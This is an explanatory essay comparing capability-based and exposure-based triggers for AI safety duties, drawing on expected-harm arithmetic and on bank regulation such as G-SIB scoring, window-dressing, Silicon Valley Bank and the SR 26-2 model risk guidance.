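# Should AI safety duties follow the scale of deployment or the capability of the model?

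## Capability, exposure and the question of who owes the duty

Some rules on artificial intelligence apply to a system because of what its model can do, which legislators usually estimate from the computation used to train it. Others apply because of how an organisation uses the system: how many people it serves, what decisions depend on it and how private its data are. The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many products, by their capabilities. The choice of approach matters because the two cover different systems and often place duties on different organisations.

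Two hypothetical systems show how duties based on scale differ from duties based on capability. One is a chatbot that answers household questions about bills, benefits and medicines. Ten million people use it, but it runs on a small, cheap model that is far less capable than the best ones. The other is a model with expert-level skill in biology and computer security, available only to fifty vetted researchers. A rule based on the number of users would cover the chatbot but not the research model, and a rule based on dangerous capabilities would do the reverse.

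Capability means what a model can do, including dangerous things, regardless of who uses it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, qualifies this by referring to how well a system performs a task "in specific conditions". Those conditions matter more than they used to because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power it gets while it works on an answer. So the same model can be more capable in one product than in another.

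Exposure means how much a particular deployment puts at stake, and it has four parts:

- the people affected, including those who never touch the system, such as loan applicants whom a bank scores with it (reach, the number of people who interact with it directly, is narrower);
- the number of decisions or transactions, which can be enormous even when the only user is one company;
- the sensitivity of the data, with health records near the top of the scale;
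- irreversibility, or how hard it is to undo an action or repair the harm.

The number of cases a system handles, the sensitivity of its data and the reversibility of its decisions can vary independently. Van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, imagines a government office that screens asylum applications with a small language model. Such an office might handle only a few thousand cases a year, but the files contain intimate details, and it may be impossible to bring back an applicant who was wrongly refused.

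### The arithmetic of expected harm

Disaster planners have long divided risk into parts. *Disaster risk* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity (the ability to cope). In a flood, the hazard is the water, the exposure is the houses on the flood plain, and the vulnerability is whatever makes those houses or their occupants easier to hurt. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies this scheme to AI but replaces capacity with "response", meaning governance and other countermeasures.

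A model's capability mostly counts as hazard. Exposure is broader in AI rules than in flood planning because it includes irreversibility and the sensitivity of data. A flood planner would probably count the first as severity and some of the second as vulnerability. Under either definition, harm requires both a hazard and someone or something exposed to it.

To compare systems, one can turn the scheme into a number. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. For a system that people use again and again, that comes to:

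expected harm per year = number of uses × probability of harm per use × severity of the harm

With invented figures for the two systems:

| | Household chatbot | Restricted research model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 50 |
| Uses per year | 1 billion | 100,000 |
| Probability of harm per use | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5 billion |
| Severity of one harm | $2,000 | $100 billion |
| Harmful events expected per year | 1,000 | 0.00002 |
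| Expected harm per year | $2 million | $2 million |

The chatbot's harms are things like a benefit claim missed because of bad advice, while the research model's harm is a disaster such as an engineered pathogen or a long attack on a power grid. Exposure determines the number of uses. Capability mainly affects severity, but it also changes the probability of harm in both directions, because a better model makes fewer mistakes with household bills and gives more help to someone planning an attack. Vulnerability raises severity, since a $2,000 loss that is a nuisance to one user can lead to another's eviction.

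### Where the multiplication fails

The two totals are equal, but hardly anyone would treat the systems alike. About a thousand chatbot users lose money every year, so the company can budget for compensation and work through the most common errors. The research model would run without incident in 49,999 years out of 50,000, but in the remaining year it would do more damage than most companies could pay for. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* calls the risk from frequent, mild events "extensive" and the risk from rare, severe ones "intensive". An average puts both on one scale and omits whether anyone could recover from the rare kind, which is what people most want to know about it.

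The research model's risk is also harder to estimate. A thousand harms a year are enough to estimate the chatbot's error rate to within a few per cent, but there are no harms to count for the research model. If its true chance of disaster were ten times the figure in the table, ten years without a disaster would still be 99.8 per cent likely, compared with 99.98 per cent if the table is right. A clean record would therefore be almost no help in deciding which figure is correct.

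That leaves expert judgement, which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by putting such questions to 272 experts over three rounds and showing them one another's reasons between rounds. On average, the experts put the chance of dangerous AI capabilities causing a catastrophe within five years at 21.5 per cent, assuming no new safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. The figure covers all AI systems together, and Saeri and colleagues present it as a summary of belief, not a measured frequency. But if it is roughly right, one in 5 billion is probably much too low for a model of this kind.

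Some uses also carry more risk than others. Nearly all of the research model's risk may come from a single malicious user, or from a thief who copies the model. Adding another fifty honest biologists would double the number of uses but barely change the danger.

Correlated errors cause a different kind of failure because they make the number of harms vary more from year to year without changing the average. If the chatbot's mistakes are independent, it causes between 900 and 1,100 harms in nearly every year. Suppose instead that they all come from one faulty update, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year and harms 100,000 people when it does. The average is still 1,000 a year, but help lines and courts that can handle 1,000 cases may not be able to handle 100,000.

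Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give this a formula. Take N trading programs and look only at the part of each one's trades that does not push the price towards its true value. If that part has variance σ² for a single program and an average correlation of ρ between programs, the variance of the group's average is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding more programs shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second as a floor on the variance. When Ross and colleagues ran seven language models through 64 trading scenarios, this floor was about 0.010, roughly half the variance of a single model. The correlation was also higher between more capable models. In a simulated market, adding language-model traders brought prices closer to true value. The researchers then gave every trader the same commentary, which falsely claimed that their fair-value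 figure was 25 to 30 per cent too high and that they should trade on a lower one. With this commentary, pricing errors grew as the models' share of the market increased, reaching up to five to seven times the baseline. Seven models and one simulated market are limited evidence for a general law, and it is unclear whether other fields behave this way. If the pattern holds, though, capability and exposure cannot be treated as separate factors and multiplied, because better models would make scale more dangerous when information is bad and safer when it is good.

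Some harms appear only when many organisations rely on the same model. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to 20 employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them. That makes 2,000 wrong rejections, however they are distributed. If the 20 programs err independently, almost nobody is wrongly rejected by all 20 employers, but if every employer uses the same program, 100 people are. Kleinberg and Raghavan made the general argument in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their argument that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off.

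*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a single shared algorithm raises the risk of systematically shutting people out. The hiring example does make this risk look larger, because it compares one program with 20 perfectly independent ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that separately developed models may share weaknesses. Still, where the harm does occur, no employer could find it in its own records, which would show an ordinary 10 per cent error rate.

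### Who can see what

That blind spot is one case of a wider problem. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, count seven stages at which a law could intervene, from chip designers to end users. Four parties matter most for safety duties. A developer trains a model. A system provider builds it into a product, for instance software that assesses loan applications. A deployer, here a bank, uses the product under its own authority. The affected person is the applicant. (EU law uses "provider" for whoever develops a model or a system and places it on the market, so the word can cover both of the first two.)

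Suppose the bank wrongly refuses someone a loan. The developer knows what went into the training data and how the model did in tests, and it alone can retrain the model or withhold it. But it may not know that anyone is using the model to decide loans, and if it published the model for download, it may not even know how many copies are running. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, cites a transparency index in which developers scored 15 per cent on average for information about the effects of their models, the lowest score in any area.

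The system provider chose the instructions, the data fields and the cut-off score. The bank knows who applied, whom it refused and who later complained. It can involve a loan officer in the decision or reverse it, but it cannot look inside the model. The applicant may know only about the refusal, not whether AI was involved.

Each party can therefore blame something another party controlled, and often do so honestly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this spread of responsibility as one reason it is uncertain whether existing liability law will work for AI.

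### Trigger, bearer and weight

Arguments about whether to regulate the model or its use tend to conflate a duty's trigger (the fact that makes it apply), its bearer (who has to carry it out) and its weight (how demanding it is). These can vary separately. A law could require a developer to commission outside tests once its model has a million users, which makes exposure the trigger and the developer the bearer. Another law could require any company that uses a model with advanced hacking skills to keep logs, which makes capability the trigger and the deployer the bearer. In both cases the weight could range from a one-page notice to an annual audit, and a legislator might lighten it for small firms. Matching weight to risk, and sometimes to the size of the bearer, is called proportionality.

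The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes four kinds of quantity that could trigger a duty: facts about the developer, such as head count; the resources used to build the model, including computation; the model's results in tests; and its impact, such as the number of commercial users. By default, it advises choosing the quantity that fits the purpose of the law. It adds that timing limits the choice, because a developer can estimate training computation before training starts, but test results exist only once there is a model, and impact becomes visible only after release. A duty to take care over training data makes little sense if the trigger comes a year after training ended. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer triggers based on the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, because models change too fast for any technical definition to last.

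Who should owe a safety duty depends on who can act to prevent the harm. Lawyers call the party that can do so at the lowest cost the "least-cost avoider", and Curl and Rozenshtein list this among their factors for designing a law. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated users and affected people as the most vulnerable to nearly all of 24 risks, but gave affected people a median responsibility of 2 to 3 out of 5. They gave developers of general-purpose models 4 to 5, as they did governments and standards bodies. These ratings suggest who should owe a duty but leave open what should trigger it, since a developer can owe one because its model is powerful or because millions of people depend on it.

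### The case for each trigger

The case for basing safety duties on capability is that if a single use of a model can cause a catastrophe, a rule that applies only once the model has many users comes too late. Theft or public release can also take a model from fifty users to anyone with the hardware to run it. Saeri and colleagues argue that for the most severe risks, action by deployers and users would come too late or be too small in scale. Work on the model also protects every product built on it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that a test based on training computation is objective, can be applied in advance and places little burden on small firms and universities, because only very costly models meet it. The article concedes that computation does not track all the risks and should only trigger further scrutiny.

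The case for basing duties on exposure rests on harm that has already happened. The Dutch tax agency looked for benefit fraud with a simple risk-profiling algorithm that used traits such as dual nationality and income. Van der Geest reports that this led to unjust debt collection, separated families and suicides. No plausible capability test would have flagged the program. It was dangerous because of the authority behind it and the position of the people it flagged, which are facts about the deployment. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues more broadly that nobody can determine a system's risk without observing it in use, and notes that the law does not lock everyone up as a precaution even though every person is capable of crime. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect rules on use to be at least as burdensome as rules on models, because compliance costs can deter companies from adopting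 AI at all.

Much of the disagreement is about how long a dangerous ability takes to reach someone who will do damage with it. If that usually takes months of visible growth, regulators can monitor exposure and step in, but if a leaked file is enough, they would need to act before the model has any users.

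## Bank rules that tighten with the size and connections of the bank

Bank supervisors have tied duties to exposure for years, and they have much better data than anyone who regulates AI. After the financial crisis of 2008, they wanted extra capital in the banks whose collapse would do the most damage. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' own money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards countries write into their own laws, uses a score to identify these banks. The Financial Stability Board publishes the list each November and named 29 banks in 2025.

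The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the rulebook chapter that sets out the scoring method, measures a bank's importance by the impact its failure would have on the global financial system and the wider economy. The score leaves out how likely the bank is to fail, so a cautious bank and a reckless one with the same balance sheet get the same score. Supervisors deal with recklessness through other rules. The score also covers the bank as a whole, while supervisors grade the individual models it uses under separate guidance.

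### Scoring a bank

The method has 13 indicators in five categories, and each category makes up 20 per cent of the score:

- size, meaning the bank's total exposures (its loans and other assets, plus commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet);
- interconnectedness, meaning what it is owed by other financial firms, what it owes them, and the securities it has issued;
- substitutability, or how hard its customers would find it to replace, which the Committee judges from payments, custody (looking after securities for investors), underwriting and trading volume;
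- complexity, which covers privately negotiated derivatives, assets with no reliable market price, and securities that the bank holds for trading or sale;
- cross-border activity, meaning claims and liabilities outside the home country.

For each indicator, the Committee works out the bank's share of the global total and expresses it in points:

indicator score = 10,000 × the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample

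The sample contains the world's 75 largest banks, any other bank on the previous year's list, and any that national supervisors add. A bank that handles 3 per cent of the sample's payments gets 300 points for payments. The Committee averages the indicators within each category, counting underwriting and trading volume half as much as payments and custody. It then averages the five categories and rounds the result.

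Take an invented bank that is a middling lender but runs a very large custody business:

| Category | Share of the global total | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures 1.5% | 150 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial firms 1.8%, debts to them 1.5%, securities issued 1.2% | 150 |
| Substitutability | Custody 14%, payments 5%, underwriting 1%, trading volume 1% | 667, capped at 500 |
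| Complexity | Derivatives 4.5%, hard-to-value assets 1.8%, securities for trading or sale 1.8% | 270 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims 1.2%, liabilities 0.8% | 100 |

The five category scores add up to 1,170, so the bank's score is 234. The BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, publishes the table that turns scores into capital:

| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
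|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's total assets, with risky loans counted more heavily than safe government bonds. If the invented bank has €500 billion of them, its score of 234 means it must hold €7.5 billion in extra capital. Real banks move between these steps every year. In the November 2026 assessment, BNP Paribas's requirement rose to 2 per cent and MUFG's fell to 1 per cent, as Walker (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*.

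The cap on substitutability matters for anyone who wants to copy the method. The Committee introduced it after finding that this category raised the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody more than intended. The invented bank is already over the cap, so it could double its custody business without raising its substitutability score, although its customers would then depend on it even more. The Committee has said it wants to find a method that would let it remove the cap.

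The score measures each bank's share of the sample total, so if every bank in the sample doubled in size, no score would change. This keeps the list short, but the score cannot show whether the banking system as a whole has become more dangerous. Supervisors can override the result only in exceptional cases, and they need stronger grounds to move a bank down than to move it up.

### Shrinking for the new year

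The invented bank scores five points too high for the lowest step. If it cut its derivatives by about a sixth, its share of the global total would fall from 4.5 to 3.75 per cent, its score would drop to 229 and it would need €2.5 billion less capital. Most of the indicators are based on the bank's position on the last day of its financial year, so it could do what supervisors call window-dressing, letting contracts lapse in December and writing new ones in January.

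American banks do show this kind of dip. In *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) found that derivatives at the largest US banks fell by 13.4 per cent in the fourth quarter. Total exposures fell by 0.8 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. But trading is slow over the holidays anyway, and several other rules and taxes use year-end figures, so a dip alone cannot show that the score caused it.

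Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, had the data to separate these causes. They used confidential quarterly figures from 70 large banks in 16 jurisdictions, running from 2010 to mid-2022. That gave them several years before the extra capital began to phase in, in 2016, and several years after. They measured each bank's year-end dip as

[(Q3 − Q4) + (Q1 − Q4)] ÷ [½ × (Q3 + Q1)] × 100

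where Q4 is the amount at the end of the year and Q3 and Q1 are the amounts a quarter earlier and a quarter later. A bank that goes from 100 to 90 and back to 100 has a dip of 20. The researchers then compared banks close to the edge of a bucket (one of the score ranges in the table) with banks far from any edge, before and after 2016. If holidays or general accounting habits were the whole story, the gap between the two groups should not have changed.

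The two groups had behaved much alike before, but afterwards the banks near an edge cut their derivatives significantly more. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the year-end fall in derivatives to the scoring method, which comes to about €30 trillion, or around 5 per cent of the world total. In a later policy brief, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), they give a range of 3 to 5 per cent. These are notional amounts, the sums banks use to calculate payments under a contract. The money at risk is far smaller, which probably helps to explain why derivatives are so convenient to cut. The researchers also found a link for repos (short-term loans secured on bonds and other securities), but are less sure of it.

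Banks that expected to finish just below a bucket threshold made the sharpest cuts. Banks just above a threshold made smaller cuts, perhaps because they expected supervisors to put them back in the higher bucket anyway.

Window-dressing also changes which banks carry the duty. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) studied the practice in the European Union in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*. Naylor and colleagues cite their later estimate that window-dressing lowered requirements for up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, and kept three of those off the list.

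The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, disputes the evidence. Its paper *GSIB scores and window dressing* examined US data from 2018 to 2023 and found no clear and compelling case that its members systematically window-dress their scores. However, those data begin after the capital requirement took effect, so they cannot show whether the banks behaved differently before it. The study by Naylor and colleagues is persuasive because it makes that comparison.

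Some shrinking is intended, because the Basel Committee wants banks to have a reason to become less important. *G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics* (2024), a review of the scheme's first ten years, found that the listed banks had adjusted their balance sheets broadly in line with its incentives. A bank that permanently sells a business makes its own failure less damaging, but cutting its activity only for the last week of December just makes it look that way.

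Averaging the figures over the year would remove most of the reward for shrinking the balance sheet in December. In its consultation, the Committee considered month-end, quarter-end and daily averages and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window-dressing and opened a consultation on the scoring method. Banks must do more work to report more frequent figures, but fewer banks may have to report. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculates that raising the disclosure threshold from €200 billion to €350 billion would cut the pool of additional reporting banks by 60 per cent.

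### When two buffers cover one risk

Naylor and colleagues noticed less window-dressing among banks whose home country already required them to hold more capital than the requirement based on their global score. Many countries also score banks on their importance to the domestic economy. Under the Basel standard, a bank that is important both globally and at home must meet the higher of the two requirements. If the domestic requirement is higher, a few more points on the global score usually don't increase the capital the bank must hold.

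The EU's Capital Requirements Directive also applies only the higher of a bank's global and domestic buffers. A bank with a global buffer of 1.5 per cent and a domestic buffer of 2 per cent holds 2 per cent, because both buffers address the damage that its failure would do, and adding them would count that damage twice.

National authorities can impose a third buffer, the systemic risk buffer, against dangers such as heavy mortgage lending across a whole country. Since the end of 2020, banks have had to hold it on top of the higher of the other two. If the authorities set it at 1 per cent, the bank in the example holds 3 per cent instead of 2. Before that change, EU law usually applied only the highest of the three, so the bank would have stayed at 2 per cent, with nothing extra to cover the mortgage risk.

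Adding the buffers together is fair only if they cover different risks, so the directive forbids authorities from using the systemic risk buffer for risks that the other buffers already cover. If the combined rate would exceed 5 per cent, the authority also needs the European Commission's permission. Deciding what counts as the same risk is hard. If a bank is important at home because it holds a fifth of the country's mortgages, for example, the authority has to judge how much of the mortgage risk the domestic buffer already covers.

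### Silicon Valley Bank and the lighter tier

The United States applies a version of the Basel score to its largest banks and sorts the others into tiers, mostly by total assets. After the 2008 crisis, Congress set stricter standards for bank groups with at least $50 billion. The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 raised that line to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, decide what to ask of groups between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed's rules of 2019 created four categories:

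| Category | Which US bank groups fall into it |
|---|---|
| I | Globally important banks |
| II | Assets of $700 billion or more, or $75 billion of cross-border activity |
| III | Assets of $250 billion or more, or $75 billion in non-bank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure |
| IV | Other groups with assets of $100 billion or more |

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors. Its parent group had $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later, which put it in Category IV, the category with the lightest rules of the four. The bank had invested much of the new money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them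 to ask for another $100 billion on 10 March, the day regulators closed it. The two sums together were about 85 per cent of its deposits. The Federal Reserve's review compares this with Washington Mutual, which lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008.

Two days after the closure, the government guaranteed every deposit in the bank, using an exception that the law reserves for threats to the whole financial system. The Fed had earlier treated the bank as one that could safely have lighter rules.

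The Basel score would not have caught it either. The worked example in an earlier version of the Basel Committee's method uses a global total of €80 trillion for size. Against that total, the bank's assets of about €200 billion would get 25 points for size, which adds 5 to an overall score that has to reach 130. The bank was fragile because of the kind of depositor it had. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insured limit, and many of the depositors knew one another, took advice from the same venture capitalists and could move their money by phone. None of the 13 indicators measures that. This is the same problem as correlated errors among algorithms, but among depositors.

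Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, which the Fed published in April 2023. It concludes that the 2019 rules and a gentler style of supervision had hindered effective oversight by lowering standards, making the rules more complex and discouraging supervisors from being assertive. It estimates that under the older rules the bank would have needed enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and would have been about 9 per cent short in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023. Those rules would also have required it to deduct from its capital about $1.9 billion in losses on bonds it had not yet sold.

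Defenders of the lighter tier reply that bad management and slow supervision mattered more, and the same review contains plenty of evidence for this. It calls the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". The bank had dropped hedges against rising interest rates, and when its own models showed too much risk, it changed their assumptions. Supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks, but did not force it to fix them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached much the same view in a preliminary review that April. Heavier rules also don't guarantee that a bank will stay sound. Credit Suisse, which was on the list of globally important banks, needed a rescue takeover nine days after Silicon Valley Bank closed.

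The older rules would probably not have saved the bank once the run had started, since no liquidity requirement in use covers the loss of 85 per cent of deposits in two days. The Fed's stress tests at the time would not have helped much either, because their main scenarios assumed falling interest rates. But a visible shortfall in December would have forced the bank to act three months earlier, when it still had time to raise money quietly. The lighter tier therefore helps to explain why nobody made the bank deal with the trouble that mismanagement had caused.

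Growth made this worse because the Fed places a bank in a tier by its average assets over four quarters and then gives it time to comply with each new requirement. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years but would not have faced its first Fed stress test until 2024.

### Moving the lines in 2026

Regulators are now relaxing the American thresholds again. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that banks hoped the agencies would link the thresholds to economic growth. Later in June, *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* (Walker, 2026) named Deutsche Bank's US arm and American Express among the biggest beneficiaries of the proposed update.

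The argument for adjusting the thresholds is that a fixed dollar amount becomes stricter every year without anyone deciding it should. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that some thresholds had not changed in four decades, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The Fed is preparing a proposal to adjust the dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years. Such indexing would have made little difference to Silicon Valley Bank, because almost none of the bank's growth came from inflation.

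The extra capital for the very largest banks is changing for a similar reason. American banks calculate their score in two ways and apply whichever gives the higher requirement. The first way is close to Basel's. The second multiplies each of the bank's amounts by a fixed coefficient instead of taking its share of a global total, so a bank's score rises as the economy grows even if its share stays the same. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed lowering some of the coefficients and then adjusting them every year for growth and inflation. *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, a critical analysis on the trade site Risk.net, reports the Fed's projections that the whole proposal would lower scores by 22 per cent and the extra capital by 10 per cent, while simply updating the coefficients would lower scores by 17.4 per cent and the extra capital by 2.4 per cent.

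*The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, from the banks' trade body, the Financial Services Forum, argues for a larger adjustment that fully reflects the 91 per cent growth in the nominal economy since the end of 2012. That is reasonable if a bank's importance depends on its share of the economy, but growth is no reason to lighten the duty if importance depends on how many people lose money when the bank fails or how large a rescue would have to be.

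Bowman said on 1 December that the Fed expected to finish the rule shortly. For now, the gap between American and Basel requirements is the widest on record, and six US banks face higher requirements at home than under the Basel standard (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*). The Fed estimates that the wider package of capital proposals would cut core capital requirements by 4.8 per cent for banks in Categories I and II, 5.2 per cent for those in Categories III and IV, and 7.8 per cent for smaller banks (National Mortgage News, *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*).

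Small banks can qualify for lighter rules. In the EU, a bank with up to €5 billion in assets can report and disclose less if it also has a small trading book, few derivatives and mostly European business. Britain set its limit at £20 billion when it created a regime for small domestic deposit-takers in 2023, and it also requires most of the business to be domestic. American community banks can choose to meet a single capital requirement, set as a share of total assets with no risk weights. Looser conditions opened that option to 348 more of them in 2026 and left only 60 ineligible, according to Walker (2026), *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks*. The European and British tests are more instructive because a small bank with a large book of derivatives does not qualify for the lighter rules.

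### What AI regulators could borrow

An AI regulator could combine the four parts of exposure into a single score in the same way. Adding substitutability would be particularly useful, because a model inside the loan software of twenty banks would score high on it even if no borrower had heard of the model. No single bank could see this shared dependence, so the regulator would have to collect figures from all the banks or their suppliers, as the Basel Committee does to calculate its global totals.

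The evidence on window-dressing also applies to AI companies. A company that faces a heavy duty at ten million users has a reason to report 9.9 million, so a yearly average is safer than a count on one day, and several small increases in duty are safer than one large one. Silicon Valley Bank shows that rules can tighten too slowly, and an AI service can grow faster than a bank. If a regulator waits for four quarters of data and then allows a year or two for compliance, the service may have changed by the time the rules apply.

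The rule for buffers offers a way to avoid double counting, which is to apply only the stricter duty when two laws address the same risk and both duties when the risks differ. This is harder outside banking. A 2 per cent buffer is clearly stricter than a 1.5 per cent one, but two required impact assessments may each cover something the other leaves out. The nearest equivalent would be a single document that covers everything in both.

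Measurement is the biggest obstacle. Banks report in a common unit, accountants audit the figures, and a derivative on one bank's books usually has a counterpart on someone else's. AI use has no common unit, since one request to a model may produce a birthday poem and another may lead to the rejection of a thousand job applicants. Banks were able to shift some €30 trillion in derivatives around a reporting date despite close supervision, and AI companies that define their own "users" will find it easier to adjust their reported figures.

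Bank capital has no close equivalent in AI either. It absorbs losses whatever their cause, which suits banking because most of the harm is financial. Capital could cover the household chatbot's $2,000 mistakes, as might compulsory insurance, but neither can bring back a wrongly deported asylum seeker. A bank can also reduce the danger it creates by shrinking its balance sheet, while an AI developer may have no control over how many lenders rely on its model.

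The Basel Committee can base its score on a bank's size and connections because the damage from a bank's failure grows with them. The damage from a model like the restricted research one does not grow this way.

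## How banks grade their own AI models and shared suppliers

Supervisors also examine the individual models a bank uses to make decisions. A large bank may have thousands, from a formula that estimates how many borrowers will default to one that predicts how much cash a branch needs. American supervisors encourage each bank to sort its models by how much depends on them and to check the important ones most closely. This is the closest working example of safety duties that grow with a model's use, although it does not cover language models.

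The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known to bankers as SR 26-2, sets out the details. The Fed issued it on 17 April with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7.

### Which models matter

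SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The 2011 definition lacked the word "complex", and banks could read it as covering a wide range of tools, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's client memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The narrower definition saves work, but it classifies a program by how it calculates, regardless of the consequences. A fixed rule that rejects every applicant who has moved house twice in a year could turn away 100,000 people without counting as a model, as long as nobody derived it from statistics.

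If something counts as a model, the bank judges its materiality, meaning how much depends on it. Materiality combines the model's purpose with what the agencies call model exposure, which is how much the bank's own business decisions rely on the model's output. A bank can measure model exposure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is a matter of judgement, but models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank higher.

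A model can be material because of the sums it affects or because of its purpose. A model that sets interest rates on $20 billion of mortgages is material because of the sums. One that helps calculate the capital a bank must hold against a $50 million portfolio may be material because of its purpose. A model that predicts queues at branches is probably not material on either ground.

The bank also considers how likely the model is to be wrong. This inherent risk rises with complexity, the number of assumptions and poor data. A simple model can therefore need more checking than a complex one if far more money depends on it. The bank does not consider dangerous capabilities, which is reasonable for a formula that predicts loan defaults, since a criminal would have no use for it.

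Before a bank uses a material model, the developers test it on data they did not use to build it, including data from other periods. People with enough independence and standing to force changes then examine its design and assumptions. If the business need is urgent, the bank may start using the model before this validation is finished, but it should then limit the use or watch it more closely. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its estimates with what happened. If the model predicted that 2 per cent of a group of borrowers would default and 5 per cent did, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild it.

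A bank may only need to record that an immaterial model exists, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 sets no interval. This could save a lot of work at a bank with thousands of models, but a wrong grade may also go unnoticed for longer.

### Harm to the bank and harm to the customer

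The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and they measure model exposure from the bank's side. This can understate a model's importance when the harm falls mainly on customers. For example, a bank with $50 billion in assets might offer emergency loans of $500 and get 3,000 applications a year. Even if it approved them all, the loans would total $1.5 million, or 0.003 per cent of its assets. A faulty model could wrongly refuse hundreds of people who cannot pay their rent, and the bank might still reasonably call the model immaterial. The purpose test could correct this, but the agencies' examples of important purposes are regulatory compliance and financial risk. American fair-lending law forbids discrimination whatever grade the bank gives the model, but a faulty model can also harm customers without discriminating.

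The bank also assigns the grade itself, and a low grade saves it money. Unlike the Basel score, a materiality grade follows no published formula, so it is easier to understate and harder for an outsider to challenge.

### The $30 billion mark and the missing penalty

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so the bank's size matters as well as the model's importance. Sullivan & Cromwell connect the figure to the OCC's upper limit for community banks. Before April, the FDIC used a threshold of $1 billion, and the other two agencies had none. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does business unusual for a community bank. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states more firmly that the guidance generally does not apply to smaller banks without significant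 model risk.

The guidance is not binding, even for large banks. The agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The 2011 guidance was not formally binding either, but, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out, it referred to "supervisory expectations" and left banks unsure what would happen if they fell short. The change makes the gradation more of a recommended method than a duty, and a bank that skips validation but has no losses may face no criticism from supervisors.

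### The footnote on generative and agentic AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which acts on a user's behalf. The stated reason is that both are new and changing quickly. Other machine-learning models, such as a conventional credit score, remain covered. A bank therefore has detailed advice on a credit formula, but only an instruction to use its general risk management for a language model that reads the same loan application. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to sort this out themselves.

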